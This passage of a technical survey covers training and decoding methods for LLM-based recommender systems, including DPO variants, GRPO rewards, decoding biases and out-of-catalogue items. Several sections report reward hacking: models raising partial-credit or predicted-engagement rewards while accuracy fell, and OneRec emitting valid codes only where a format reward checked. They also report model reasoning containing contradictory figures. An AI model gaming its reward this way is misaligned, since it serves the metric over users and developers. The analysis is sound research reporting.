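S-DPO draws the rejected items, which researchers call negatives, at random. In a catalogue of 10,000 toys, the model usually already assigns a random toy a very low probability for this user.

Suppose the wanted title has a probability of 2%, a close rival has 5%, and the randomly drawn negative has one in a million. If training lowers only the negative's probability, to one in a hundred million, the DPO loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.01. This pair can then contribute very little to further training, even though the wanted title still ranks below its rival.

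In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of mismatch in S-DPO, an earlier method whose development Tan and Chen had also led. On Amazon's industrial supplies data, the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected titles tracked NDCG@10 poorly during training. The two agreed better on the toys data, but NDCG@10 changed too little there to support a firm conclusion.

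*SPRec* (2024) improves DPO by taking the rejected answers from titles the reference model generates. These are harder negatives than random titles because the model might recommend them. But the reference model is frozen, so its mistakes grow less like those of the model being trained.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more probable. A checkable reward comes from a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model. Tan and colleagues' method, ReRe, uses a rule that gives a generated title 1 if it is the item the user chose next and 0 otherwise.

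For each user, the model generates 16 titles. Ordinary sampling tends to produce the same few titles repeatedly, which wastes much of the group. ReRe instead uses constrained beam search, which returns 16 different catalogue titles. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then converts each reward $r_k$ into an advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

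If one of the 16 titles is correct, it has an advantage of about 3.9 and every other title has one of about −0.26. Training raises the probability of titles with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. A cap limits the effect of one update on a token, and a small penalty discourages large departures from a reference model. The updated model generates the next group of titles, so the negatives are always its current mistakes.

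The sampling method made a large difference. With the same reward, NDCG@10 on industrial supplies was 0.104 with ordinary sampling and 0.122 with beam search. Generating 24 titles and keeping 16 varied ones gave 0.112.

The simple rule treats all wrong titles alike, so Tan and colleagues added a ranking reward that penalises a wrong title more when the model ranked it higher. The penalty is proportional to 1/log(ρ + 1), where ρ is the title's rank, and the penalties in a group add up to 1. For a group of four titles with the wanted one in third place, the rewards are:

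| Rank | Title | Simple rule | With ranking reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 0 | −0.49 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0 | −0.31 |
| 3 | Wanted | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 | −0.21 |

They also tried replacing the rule with rewards that give partial credit. A semantic reward measured how similar the generated title was to the target title, and a collaborative reward used SASRec's score for the generated item. The table shows NDCG@10 for each version.

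| Reward | Industrial supplies | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule plus ranking reward | 0.1256 | 0.0762 |
| Simple rule | 0.1220 | 0.0733 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.0394 | 0.0307 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0414 | 0.0197 |

Both partial-credit rewards kept rising during training while recommendation accuracy fell. This is called reward hacking, where the model finds outputs that score well but aren't what the developers wanted. The model trained on SASRec's scores did only about half as well as SASRec itself, which reached 0.0806 on industrial supplies. The strict rule avoids reward hacking because the model earns a reward of 1 only when it produces the recorded item.

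Under the strict rule, if none of the 16 titles is correct, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. This is probably common, since even ReRe's best model had the hidden toy in its top ten for only 11% of test cases. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem for semantic IDs and gives the model hints when the target is out of reach. The ranking reward does produce a signal in such groups, but a questionable one. Its formula gives the top-ranked wrong titles negative advantages and the lower-ranked ones positive advantages, although the records contain no evidence that the user would prefer the lower-ranked titles.

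### How ReRe compares with preference training

Tan and colleagues compared ReRe with earlier methods on the two Amazon datasets and on business reviews from Yelp. Most tests used Qwen2, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows NDCG@10. D³ is a version of BIGRec that keeps the ordinary loss and changes only how the system decodes titles.

| Method | Toys | Industrial supplies | Yelp |
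|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.0374 | 0.0806 | 0.0167 |
| BIGRec | 0.0468 | 0.0997 | 0.0210 |
| D³ | 0.0612 | 0.1082 | 0.0249 |
| S-DPO | 0.0578 | 0.1082 | 0.0233 |
| SPRec | 0.0602 | 0.1139 | 0.0247 |
| ReRe, without prior fine-tuning | 0.0762 | 0.1256 | 0.0210 |
| ReRe, after fine-tuning | 0.0679 | 0.1113 | 0.0265 |

The better version of ReRe beat the best of the other methods by 25% on toys, 10% on industrial supplies and 6% on Yelp. On industrial supplies, it also beat D³ with three larger models, by 14% to 21% on average. Training on toys took only slightly longer than with S-DPO, about 4 hours compared with 3.5.

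However, neither version of ReRe did best on every dataset. The version without fine-tuning only matched BIGRec on Yelp, perhaps because local businesses appear less often in Qwen2's original training text. The fine-tuned version did worse than SPRec on industrial supplies. Tan and colleagues also did not test the masked softmax loss, so their results do not show whether reinforcement learning beats ordinary fine-tuning with a better loss. D³ equalled or beat S-DPO on all three datasets without any preference training, which gives further reason to doubt that random negatives add much.

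### Does written reasoning improve the ranking?

A language model can also write out its reasoning before it recommends. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026) describes RPORec, which trains this reasoning with rewards. A model with 0.6 billion parameters writes its reasoning and then describes an item. A separate recommendation head, similar to the ranking head in Netflix's GenRec, then picks a catalogue item based on the user's history, the reasoning and the description. The recommendation is therefore a real item even if the model describes an invented one.

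The researchers first train the head while the language model is frozen, then freeze the head and train the language model with GRPO. The GRPO rewards depend on the format of the text, how highly the head ranks the target item among random others, and the quality of the reasoning, including whether it is concise.

On three Amazon datasets, RPORec's NDCG@10 was 0.0178 for musical instruments, 0.0131 for CDs and 0.0223 for video games, compared with 0.0162, 0.0115 and 0.0206 for ReRe. The difference may come partly from the recommendation head, which ReRe lacks. A test on CDs gives more direct evidence that the reasoning helped within RPORec, because the ranking clearly got worse when the researchers removed the reasoning from the head's input.

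In a seven-day A/B test on an advertising platform, adding text from RPORec to the existing ranking model raised revenue by 1.348%. The test did not measure ranking accuracy, and because the comparison system used no language-model text, it cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning.

Better ranking does not require the reasoning to be true, either. In one of the paper's examples, from before training on the reasoning reward, the model writes in its reasoning that an album has an average rating of 4.5 from 276 ratings, but writes 4.7 from 114 in its answer. At least one pair of figures must be wrong, but none of RPORec's rewards depends on whether such facts are correct.

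Other systems have had less success with reasoning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Thinking Hurts*, found that turning on written reasoning in models such as OpenOneRec could reduce recommendation quality by up to 25%. As the reasoning got longer, the models relied more on their own text and less on the semantic IDs in the user's history. Shortening the reasoning and correcting for this bias during decoding gave better results than either the original reasoning or none. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of OpenOneRec, also reports no advantage from reasoning in their earlier models, but calls the results of their newer model promising.

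Part of the benefit of reasoning may come from training on it rather than from writing it out for each user. The OneReason developers found that training on examples with reasoning improved recommendations in several domains, even when the model then answered without reasoning. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning text with extra calculation steps on the model's internal vectors. These steps improved accuracy on three datasets, and the researchers could remove them after training without losing the gain.

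Training models to reason in ways that improve ranking seems the most promising route. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and reports the best or nearly the best NDCG across its datasets. *Direct Preference Optimization for LLM-Enhanced Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO to improve written summaries of a user's tastes, which a conventional model then uses to reorder a list. Removing the summaries reduced accuracy more than removing only DPO.

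### How reinforcement learning broke OneRec's codes

ReRe's constrained decoding prevents the model from inventing titles during training. Without this constraint, reinforcement learning can make invalid output more common. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender from the Chinese platform Kuaishou that did not start from a language model but also generates its recommendations token by token, as semantic IDs. Most of the IDs it generated were valid before reinforcement learning, but more than half matched no video afterwards.

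The report attributes this to a squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a poor recommendation, most of that probability moves to the output that is already the most likely. Other valid tokens lose probability too, until they are about as unlikely as invalid ones and the model can hardly distinguish the two.

Kuaishou's engineers added a format reward. They selected five of the 128 generated codes at random, gave each valid one an advantage of 1, and ignored the invalid ones, because penalising them would have caused more squeezing. The share of valid codes rose steadily to 95%. When the engineers instead selected the five most probable codes, all five were soon valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, because the model had learned to produce valid codes only where the reward applied.

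The format reward also increased watch time by 0.30% and time spent in the app by 0.13% in live tests. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in app time as statistically significant.

### Rewards built from behaviour

OneRec's main reward is a preference score from a neural network that combines signals such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time into one number for each user and video. Unlike ReRe's rule, the network can score any video, including those the user has never seen, but its score is only a prediction. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), which describes a generative search system, argues that such reward models fit a narrow part of past behaviour too closely and encourage reward hacking.

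OneRec's tests produced what its report calls slight reward hacking. To compare training settings, the engineers used a single reward, the predicted probability that a user would view a video. Letting the current model generate its own training examples raised this prediction by 5.6%, but raised time spent in the app by only 0.04%.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) therefore adds rewards based on what users did. Raw watch time would favour long videos, so the system compares each viewing with the same user's viewings of videos of similar length. Watching 50 seconds of a one-minute video earns a high reward if the user normally leaves such videos after 20 seconds. These rewards have no prediction error, but they exist only for videos that the user was able to watch.

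Real behaviour is still an ambiguous sign of what users want. In one OneRec test with 32 generated videos per request, training on predicted viewing increased the gain in watch time over Kuaishou's older system from 1.6% to 3.2%, but the fall in the number of videos viewed also grew from 4.2% to 9.9%. The model may have recommended videos that users wanted to finish or videos that are hard to stop watching, and the reward is the same in either case. The full preference score did better, raising both measures slightly.

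Rewards based on user behaviour can also favour content that the operator does not want. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed many more videos from accounts that repackage viral clips. The engineers then reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a set limit. Exposure of the videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app time remained stable. Changing the reward gave the operator effective control, but the engineers had to judge for themselves that the videos were undesirable, because the viewing data had counted in the videos' favour.

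Purchases are stronger evidence of interest than clicks, since they cost the user money, but they do not show why the user chose the item. Suppose someone asks for a game under 20 dollars, sees nothing suitable and buys one for 30. A reward based on purchases gives full credit for the 30-dollar game and none for a suitable 15-dollar game that the shop never showed. To train a model to respect the price limit, developers need a reward based on whether the price fits the request.

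## How decoding distorts the recommended list

Decoding turns the model's token probabilities into a list of items, and it can rank the items badly even when the probabilities are good. Many generative recommenders took their decoding method unchanged from systems that write ordinary text. Those systems usually need one good answer, whereas a recommender needs ten different items from a fixed catalogue.

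### Dividing the score by length

In practice, beam search adds the logarithms of a title's token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives the same ranking. For a prompt *x* and a title with the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the score after position *t* is

$$S(y_{\le t}) = S(y_{<t}) + \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

No logarithm of a probability is above zero, so a score can only stay level or fall as the title gets longer. In ordinary text generation, this would favour short outputs. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the finished score by a power of the number of tokens, |*y*|:

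$$S_{norm}(y) = \frac{S(y)}{|y|^{c}}$$

With *c* = 1, the result is the average logarithm per token. With *c* = 0, there is no division.

Suppose a shop sells many games, including *Copper Tide* and *Copper Lantern and the Lost Harbour*, and each word is one token.

| Title | Token probabilities | Probability of title | Sum of logarithms | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Copper Tide* | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.15 |
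| *Copper Lantern and the Lost Harbour* | 0.2, 0.3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.06 | −2.81 | −0.47 |

*Copper Tide* is the more likely title, but dividing each title's total log-probability by its length ranks the longer title first. No other title in the shop begins with "Copper Lantern", so the last four words are certain once the model has generated those two. They leave the total log-probability unchanged but triple the number of tokens. Even a mild exponent of 0.2 on the length reverses the order, and a seller could move a product up the list by giving it a longer name.

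*Decoding Matters* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "ghost tokens" for tokens whose probability is close to 1 once the preceding tokens are fixed. It called the advantage that titles gain from these tokens when scores are divided by length "amplification bias". In the paper's Amazon data, titles of musical instruments averaged 19.3 tokens, but only 4.3 after ghost tokens were removed. For CDs, the average fell from 7.6 to 3.3. Removing ghost tokens also reduced the variance in title length for musical instruments from 55.7 to 1.7. Ghost tokens are therefore the main reason long titles are long, and dividing by length mainly favors titles that contain many of them.

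### Similar items and copies from the history

Bao and colleagues also compared BIGRec's lists with those of SASRec, which uses no text. Across six Amazon datasets, BIGRec's ten recommendations began with more similar words and came from a narrower range of categories. They also resembled the items in the user's history more closely, in both wording and category. A typical list might contain both "PlayStation 3" and "PlayStation 4".

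Beam search contributes to this because titles with the same beginning share part of their score. In the three-game shop with *Copper Tide*, *Copper Lantern* and *Moss Parade*, suppose the model gives "Copper" 80% and "Moss" 20%, and after "Copper" it gives "Tide" 73% and "Lantern" 27%. A search with two beams returns *Copper Tide* at 0.58 and *Copper Lantern* at 0.22, while *Moss Parade* just misses the list at 0.20. The search correctly finds the two most probable games, but because it scores each game separately, it doesn't account for how alike they are.

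The copying probably has a different cause. Language models learn to find earlier occurrences of a phrase in their input and repeat what came next. A recommender's input is full of titles the user has already bought.

Some similarity between recommended items can be acceptable. SASRec's lists also contained similar items, and users often return to the same category. Bao and colleagues therefore wanted to reduce the similarity without eliminating it.

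### D³ and its text-free assistant

Their method, D³, which stands for debiasing-diversifying decoding, makes two changes. It drops the division by length, and it adds scores from a conventional recommender that sees no text, for which they used SASRec. Let $p_{TF}(i)$ be the probability that the text-free model gives to item *i*. The system converts these item probabilities into token scores by adding up the matching items, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues did for their training labels:

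$$S_{TF}(y_{\le t}) = S_{TF}(y_{<t}) + \log \frac{\sum_{i \text{ matching } y_{\le t}} p_{TF}(i)}{\sum_{i \text{ matching } y_{<t}} p_{TF}(i)}$$

The beam search then uses a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$S_{D^3} = w\,S + (1-w)\,S_{TF}$$

Suppose SASRec gives *Copper Tide* 20%, *Copper Lantern* 10% and *Moss Parade* 70%, and *w* is 0.7. The combined scores are −0.86 for *Copper Tide*, −1.23 for *Moss Parade* and −1.76 for *Copper Lantern*, so *Moss Parade* ranks second.

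When the text-free scores are added up over a finished title, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only the logarithm of SASRec's probability for that item. D³ therefore ranks finished items by a weighted average of two recommenders' log-probabilities. This could improve accuracy simply because the two models have different strengths, whether or not the list becomes more varied.

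Bao and colleagues tested each change separately, using a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion parameters. The table shows HR@10 on five of the datasets.

| Decoding | Instruments | Books | Sports | Toys | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BIGRec | 0.1062 | 0.0308 | 0.1171 | 0.0965 | 0.0610 |
| No length division | 0.1086 | 0.0309 | 0.1192 | 0.1006 | 0.0732 |
| SASRec's scores, with length division | 0.1093 | 0.0353 | 0.1200 | 0.0975 | 0.0659 |
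| Both changes (D³) | 0.1111 | 0.0354 | 0.1215 | 0.1025 | 0.0767 |

D³ also beat the original decoding on CDs, though the paper gives D³'s hit ratio as 0.109 in one place and 0.119 in another. On books, nearly all of the improvement came from SASRec's scores, while on games and toys, dropping the length division helped more.

SASRec's scores also increased the variety of categories in the lists. Raising the temperature did too, but it lowered NDCG@10 on five of the six datasets.

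An operator can also use the text-free scores to steer the list. When Bao and colleagues applied them only to items in one chosen category, that category's share of the recommendations rose, and so did accuracy within it. The operator could, for example, promote computer books to programmers without retraining the language model.

### How much a token reveals about the item

Whether a token counts as a ghost token depends on the probability a particular model gives it. In *IGD*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced this criterion with information gain, the amount by which a token reduces uncertainty about which item the title will name. Information gain depends only on the titles and how often people chose them.

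Entropy expresses that uncertainty in bits. If *p(i)* is item *i*'s share of past choices among the items that still match the text so far, then

$$H(y_{\le t}) = -\sum_{i \text{ matching } y_{\le t}} p(i) \log_2 p(i)$$

$$IG(y_t) = H(y_{<t}) - H(y_{\le t})$$

If customers choose the three games in the small shop equally often, the entropy before the first word is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. "Copper" leaves two equally likely games and an entropy of 1 bit, so its information gain is 0.58 bits. "Tide" then identifies the game, for a gain of 1 bit. "Moss" has a gain of 1.58 bits because only one title begins with it, so "Parade" adds no information.

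Most tokens in real titles have zero information gain, as "Parade" does. In four Amazon datasets, Lin and colleagues found that the share of such tokens was 56% for CDs, 61% for games, 72% for toys and 73% for books.

Much of the training also goes to zero-gain tokens. During the first pass through the data, the loss on these tokens fell quickly, while the loss on the others stayed relatively high. Learning to predict zero-gain tokens does little for the ranking, because the loss at a position with only one valid token consists entirely of the validity term.

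### Changing the training weights and the decoding score

IGD multiplies the loss on each zero-gain token by a number β between 0 and 1 and leaves the other tokens at full weight. It then divides the total by the sum of the weights. In *Copper Lantern and the Lost Harbour*, two of the six tokens involve a choice, so they carry a third of the weight in ordinary training and 83% with β = 0.1. IGD is milder than the masked softmax loss, which ignores forced tokens.

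IGD's second change is to the beam search score:

$$S(y_{\le t}) = S(y_{<t}) + \left(1 - \alpha\,\widetilde{IG}(y_t)\right) \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\widetilde{IG}$ is the token's information gain, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates at each step. Log-probabilities are negative, so a multiplier below 1 raises an informative token's score. If "Moss" has a probability of 0.2 and the highest gain, then α = 0.2 gives it the score of a token with a probability of about 0.28.

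Lin and colleagues write that α = 1 restores ordinary beam search, but their formula does so at α = 0. At α = 1, the most informative token would receive no penalty, however improbable it was. They also chose α from values between 0 and 0.4, so the statement about α = 1 is almost certainly a mistake.

The IGD experiments use a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their version of D³ leaves out SASRec's scores, so it differs from BIGRec only in not dividing by length. The table shows NDCG@10.

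| Method | CDs | Games | Toys | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGRec | 0.0553 | 0.0381 | 0.0623 | 0.0211 |
| BIGRec with IGD | 0.0593 | 0.0507 | 0.0656 | 0.0294 |
| D³, without SASRec | 0.0767 | 0.0477 | 0.0698 | 0.0228 |
| D³ with IGD | 0.0801 | 0.0598 | 0.0726 | 0.0313 |

Dropping the length division alone improved NDCG@10 by 39% on CDs and 8% on books. Adding IGD to D³ brought a further 4% on CDs and toys, 25% on games and 37% on books. IGD also raised the NDCG@10 of a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, from 0.0790 to 0.0850 on CDs and from 0.0528 to 0.0734 on games.

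Most of IGD's improvement comes from giving ghost tokens less weight in training, even though researchers first noticed them as a decoding problem. On books, the training weights alone raised D³'s HR@10 from 0.0314 to 0.0422, while the new decoding score alone raised it only to 0.0318. On games, the training weights alone raised it from 0.0773 to 0.0938, and the decoding score alone raised it to 0.0790. On toys, the two changes helped about equally.

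### The remaining advantage of short titles

Without division by length, a title with more uncertain tokens accumulates more negative terms. Bao and colleagues judged that this did not matter because titles were similar enough in length once ghost tokens were set aside. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LBR* that it does matter. They sorted items into five groups by title length so that each group accounted for a fifth of users' choices in the test data. An unbiased recommender would also draw about a fifth of its recommendations from each group. BIGRec strongly favoured short titles without length division, and it favoured long ones with the standard division. The short titles were not overrepresented in the training data, so popularity does not explain the result.

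LBR, short for length bias reduction, weights each token by the number of valid tokens at its position. If there are $|V_t|$ of them, the weight is $b_t = \log_2 |V_t|$, and the score of a title is the weighted average

$$S_{LBR}(y) = \frac{\sum_t b_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_t b_t}$$

A forced token has a weight of log₂ 1, which is zero, so it affects neither sum. Suppose 16 tokens are valid at the start of a title and four are valid after "Copper". The weights are then 4 and 2, and *Copper Tide* scores −1.30 while *Copper Lantern and the Lost Harbour* scores −1.47, so the two titles are ranked correctly.

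However, averaging can also reverse a correct order. If "Moss" has a probability of 0.2 and can only lead to *Moss Parade*, that game scores −1.61 and falls below *Copper Tide*, although the model gives it twice the probability (0.20 against 0.10). If the model's probabilities are accurate, LBR makes this ranking worse. LBR can help only if the model systematically underrates titles that take several uncertain steps, and the comparison of length groups suggests that the model does.

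The accuracy results support this. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in BIGRec, the new score alone raised NDCG@5 from 0.0123 to 0.0192 on toys, from 0.0105 to 0.0218 on office products and from 0.0062 to 0.0093 on books. LBR also corrects the model's attention to the user's history, where items with long titles have more influence because they contain more tokens, but this correction improved accuracy much less.

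Li and colleagues tested D³ and IGD on the same data, with both BIGRec and LLaRA. The table shows NDCG@10.

| Method | BIGRec: toys | BIGRec: office | BIGRec: books | LLaRA: toys | LLaRA: office | LLaRA: books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.0155 | 0.0226 | 0.0090 | 0.0169 | 0.0236 | 0.0096 |
| D³ | 0.0162 | 0.0237 | 0.0081 | 0.0172 | 0.0240 | 0.0094 |
| IGD | 0.0239 | 0.0266 | 0.0084 | 0.0174 | 0.0212 | 0.0097 |
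| LBR | 0.0241 | 0.0321 | 0.0112 | 0.0253 | 0.0300 | 0.0111 |

D³ and IGD performed worse in this comparison than in their developers' tests. IGD's gain on toys was 54% with BIGRec but only 3% with LLaRA, and neither method gave a meaningful improvement on books. LBR came first throughout, but its developers ran the comparison, and no other group has yet published a replication.

Li and colleagues also left out the masked softmax loss, although several of them had helped to develop it. In the BEAR study, a BIGRec model of the same size trained with the masked loss had a higher NDCG@10 than LBR on both toys and office products, from almost the same starting points. This comparison across studies is only a rough guide, but it fits IGD's result that changes to training help more than changes to decoding. It is not known whether LBR would still improve a model trained with the masked loss.

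### Semantic IDs

Semantic IDs usually all have the same number of tokens, so dividing scores by length does not change the ranking, and amplification bias should not occur. Bao and colleagues still improved TIGER, the semantic-ID system of Rajput and colleagues, by applying D³ to it. NDCG@10 rose on all six datasets, with gains ranging from 4% on sports goods to 29% on CDs. Because the codes are equal in length, these gains must come from SASRec's scores.

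IGD has helped much less with semantic IDs than with titles. Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) added it to TIGER in *Beyond Uniform Token Training* and averaged the results over five runs. NDCG@10 improved by 1.9% on musical instruments, 0.5% on industrial supplies, 3.0% on Yelp businesses and 0.3% on MovieLens films.

One possible reason is that a four-token code can contain fewer uninformative tokens than a 15-token title. Chiu and colleagues measured what share of the remaining items each token eliminated. The first token eliminated about 99.6% of the catalogue in every dataset. The last token eliminated 62% of the remaining items for musical instruments, but only 2% for films. Films had the least informative final tokens but gained the least from IGD, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

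Chiu and colleagues did better with weights designed for semantic IDs. Their method gives more weight to tokens that separate dissimilar items, which are usually the early ones. Later in training, it also gives more weight to rare tokens, partly to avoid recommending popular items too often. It improved TIGER's NDCG@10 by 2% to 11%. *Where Reasoning Matters* supports the emphasis on early tokens. Information gain fell steadily from the first position to the last on two datasets and peaked at the second position on a third. The paper's system therefore devotes more of its internal computation to the early tokens.

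### Items that beam search discards too early

Beam search can also miss an item that has a high score. Suppose "Copper" has a probability of 60% and leads to two games with 30% each, while "Moss" has 40% and leads to a single game, *Moss Parade*. A search with one beam keeps only "Copper", so it returns a game with a probability of 30% and never considers *Moss Parade*, which has 40%.

In *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items*, Yao and Zhu (2026) calculated the exact score of every catalogue item under six trained TIGER models and checked how many of each user's ten highest-scoring items beam search had found. With 50 beams, it found between 88% and 99% of them. It had discarded every missing item at the first token.

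Yao and Zhu therefore moved beams to where the losses occurred. They kept 100 partial codes after the first token, 30 after the second and 20 after the third, the same total as keeping 50 after each. On sports goods, the share of the true top ten that the search found rose from 88.4% to 99.3%. Putting the 100 beams at the second or third token instead reduced the share to 74.9%.

This nearly perfect search improved the recommendations only slightly by the usual test. Among 35,598 users of sports goods, the number whose hidden item appeared in the top ten rose from 659 to 677. For the other 98%, the model's own ranking caused almost all the misses. The more practical benefit is speed, since the new arrangement returned the same top ten as a search with 100 beams throughout, in about 6% less decoding time.

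*From Token Generation to Item Ranking* (2026) argues more generally against relying on better decoding. No decoding method that uses only token scores can guarantee the right order if those scores lack some of the information needed to rank the items, but if they contain all of it, perfect decoding gives the same list as scoring each item directly. The paper therefore proposes DiGR, which uses semantic IDs to describe items but scores whole items instead of generating codes. It reports that DiGR consistently outperformed existing generative recommenders. The argument applies only to ranking, not to understanding requests or writing explanations.

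## Keeping generated items inside the catalogue

A better ranking helps little if some recommended items do not exist. Developers have tried three main remedies: replacing the output with the nearest real item, letting the model generate only real titles, and letting it generate only the codes of real items.

### Counting out-of-catalogue items

The standard measure is the share of recommended titles that match nothing in the service's catalogue. Liao and colleagues calculate it over lists of ten, testing 10,000 users on each of three catalogues: 11,726 games from Steam, 34,452 films and television programmes from Amazon (Movies) and 49,985 Amazon toys (Toys). Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o recommended items outside the catalogue 16% of the time on Steam, 61% on Movies and 90% on Toys. The much smaller Llama 3 had similar rates of 15%, 53% and 91%.

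These rates can include real toys that are missing from the catalogue of 49,985, as well as invented ones, because a model that has had no access to the catalogue cannot determine which toys it contains.

Newer models have the same problem. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without fine-tuning. Each model saw a user's last 30 interactions and recommended ten items. The out-of-catalogue rate was 0.6% to 2.7% for MovieLens films, 11.6% to 38.7% for Yelp businesses and 49.3% to 61.0% for Amazon toys. Ravikumar attributes this to film titles appearing many times in a model's training text, whereas most toy listings hardly appear outside shops. *SRBench* (2026) reports rates of up to 16.6% on beauty products and 17.5% on Yelp for models such as Claude Sonnet 4 when they saw only a few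 past interactions.

The measured out-of-catalogue rate also depends heavily on how researchers match generated titles to the catalogue. Exact matching is too strict, recognising only about half of the titles that a human annotator had matched to a catalogue entry. A common fuzzy rule is too lenient. It gives a perfect score whenever one title contains all the words of the other, so a catalogue entry cut down to a word or two can match almost anything. On one sample of Amazon titles, this rule put 93.8% inside the catalogue, compared with 48.9% for the annotator.

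Ravikumar instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the matching entry, if any, from eight candidates. Compared with 201 human judgements, this method underestimated the share of titles in the catalogue by 4 percentage points, while the fuzzy rule overestimated it by 14. Claude was still wrong about 22% of the individual Amazon titles, but its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. These rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different matching methods.

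In the same study, dropping items for which the model stated low confidence changed the out-of-catalogue rate by at most 1.65 percentage points. Average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 for every model and catalogue, while the share of real items ranged from 39% to 99%. A service therefore has to check generated items against the catalogue itself.

### Replacing the output with the nearest item

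BIGRec lets the model write freely and corrects the result afterwards. *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (2023), which introduced it, describes two steps. Fine-tuning first teaches the model to write the kind of title the user would like, though this may still be a nonexistent version such as "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)". The system then maps that text to real items. As *Distillation Matters* (2024) explains, it converts the text into a vector $e_{text}$ and measures the distance to the vector of every item *i*:

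$$d_i = \lVert e_{text} - e_i \rVert_2$$

BIGRec recommends the items with the smallest distances. Many later studies that use it as a baseline replace this step with constrained beam search, so their results provide little evidence about nearest-item matching.

In Liao and colleagues' tests, this matching kept every recommendation inside the catalogue, but BIGRec's hit ratio was 31% to 43% lower than SASRec's across the three datasets. Staying inside the catalogue is a weak requirement, since picking items from it at random would also meet it. Matching finds a real title close to the one the model generated, but it doesn't improve the choice. If the model writes *Copper Kingdom* and the nearest real game is *Copper Tide*, the customer gets *Copper Tide* whether or not it suits them.

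### RecLM's markers and retrieval

RecLM, Liao and colleagues' own system, allows a fairer comparison of remedies because its three versions share one language model and similar prompts. All three versions enclose each recommended item in start-of-item and end-of-item markers.

The retrieval version, RecLM-ret, looks each item up by the model's internal vector at the start marker, after a small added network has converted that vector to match the item vectors. Training combines the usual loss on the surrounding text with a retrieval loss. For *K* recommended items, with $h_j$ the converted vector at the *j*-th marker and $e_j$ the vector of the correct item, the retrieval loss is

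$$\mathcal{L}_{ret} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \sigma(h_j \cdot e_j)$$

RecLM-ret had a higher hit ratio than BIGRec on every dataset but a lower one than the version that writes titles. Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model's vectors may not line up well with the item vectors, and the model chooses an item in a single step instead of refining the choice token by token. The loss may also contribute, because it raises the score of the correct item but has no term that lowers the scores of wrong ones.

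### Constrained titles without repeats

In RecLM-cgen, the start marker switches on constrained decoding over a prefix tree of titles, and the end marker switches it off. The tree also prevents repeats, because each node stores the number of items below it and the system blocks the node once the current response has passed through it that many times. In the shop with *Copper Tide*, *Copper Lantern* and *Moss Parade*, the "Copper" node has a limit of two and the "Tide" node has a limit of one. Once the model has recommended *Copper Tide*, it can no longer choose "Tide". After it recommends *Copper Lantern*, "Copper" is blocked too, and the next title can only start with "Moss".

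RecLM-cgen's scope-mask loss works like the masked softmax loss without a temperature, but it masks the softmax only between the two markers. Elsewhere the softmax covers the full vocabulary, so the model still learns to write ordinary sentences.

Liao and colleagues added the components one at a time. The table shows HR@10.

| Version | Steam | Movies | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, free decoding | 0.0731 | 0.1331 | 0.0400 |
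| With the prefix tree | 0.0749 | 0.1400 | 0.0581 |
| With the scope mask too | 0.0746 | 0.1443 | 0.0605 |
| With conversations in the training data too | 0.0797 | 0.1424 | 0.0642 |
| With rewritten titles too (three rewards) | 0.0829 | 0.1433 | 0.0686 |
| With rewritten titles too (five rewards) | 0.0868 | 0.1467 | 0.0657 |

Adding the prefix tree and repeat counter raised the hit ratio by 45% on Toys, where 36% of the items from free decoding were outside the catalogue and 35% were repeats. The gain was small on Steam, where both figures were about 2%. On Movies it was only 5%, although 17% of items were outside the catalogue and 39% were repeats. Most hits on Movies were already at or near the top of the list, so freeing places further down added little. Because the tree and the counter were added together, these results cannot show how much each contributed.

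The scope mask had a modest effect here but a larger one when the model was tested on a catalogue it had not been trained on. A model trained on toys and tested on films had a hit ratio of 0.074 with constrained decoding alone and 0.095 with the mask. For a model trained on films and tested on toys, the ratio rose from 0.050 to 0.057.

### Rewriting the titles

Product titles are often long and uninformative, so Liao and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3 to rewrite them. For example, "SwimWays Toypedo Revolution - Colors May Vary" becomes "SwimWays Toypedo Dive Toy". Since there is no single correct rewrite, they trained the model with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using a weighted sum of five rewards.

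| Reward | What earns a high reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
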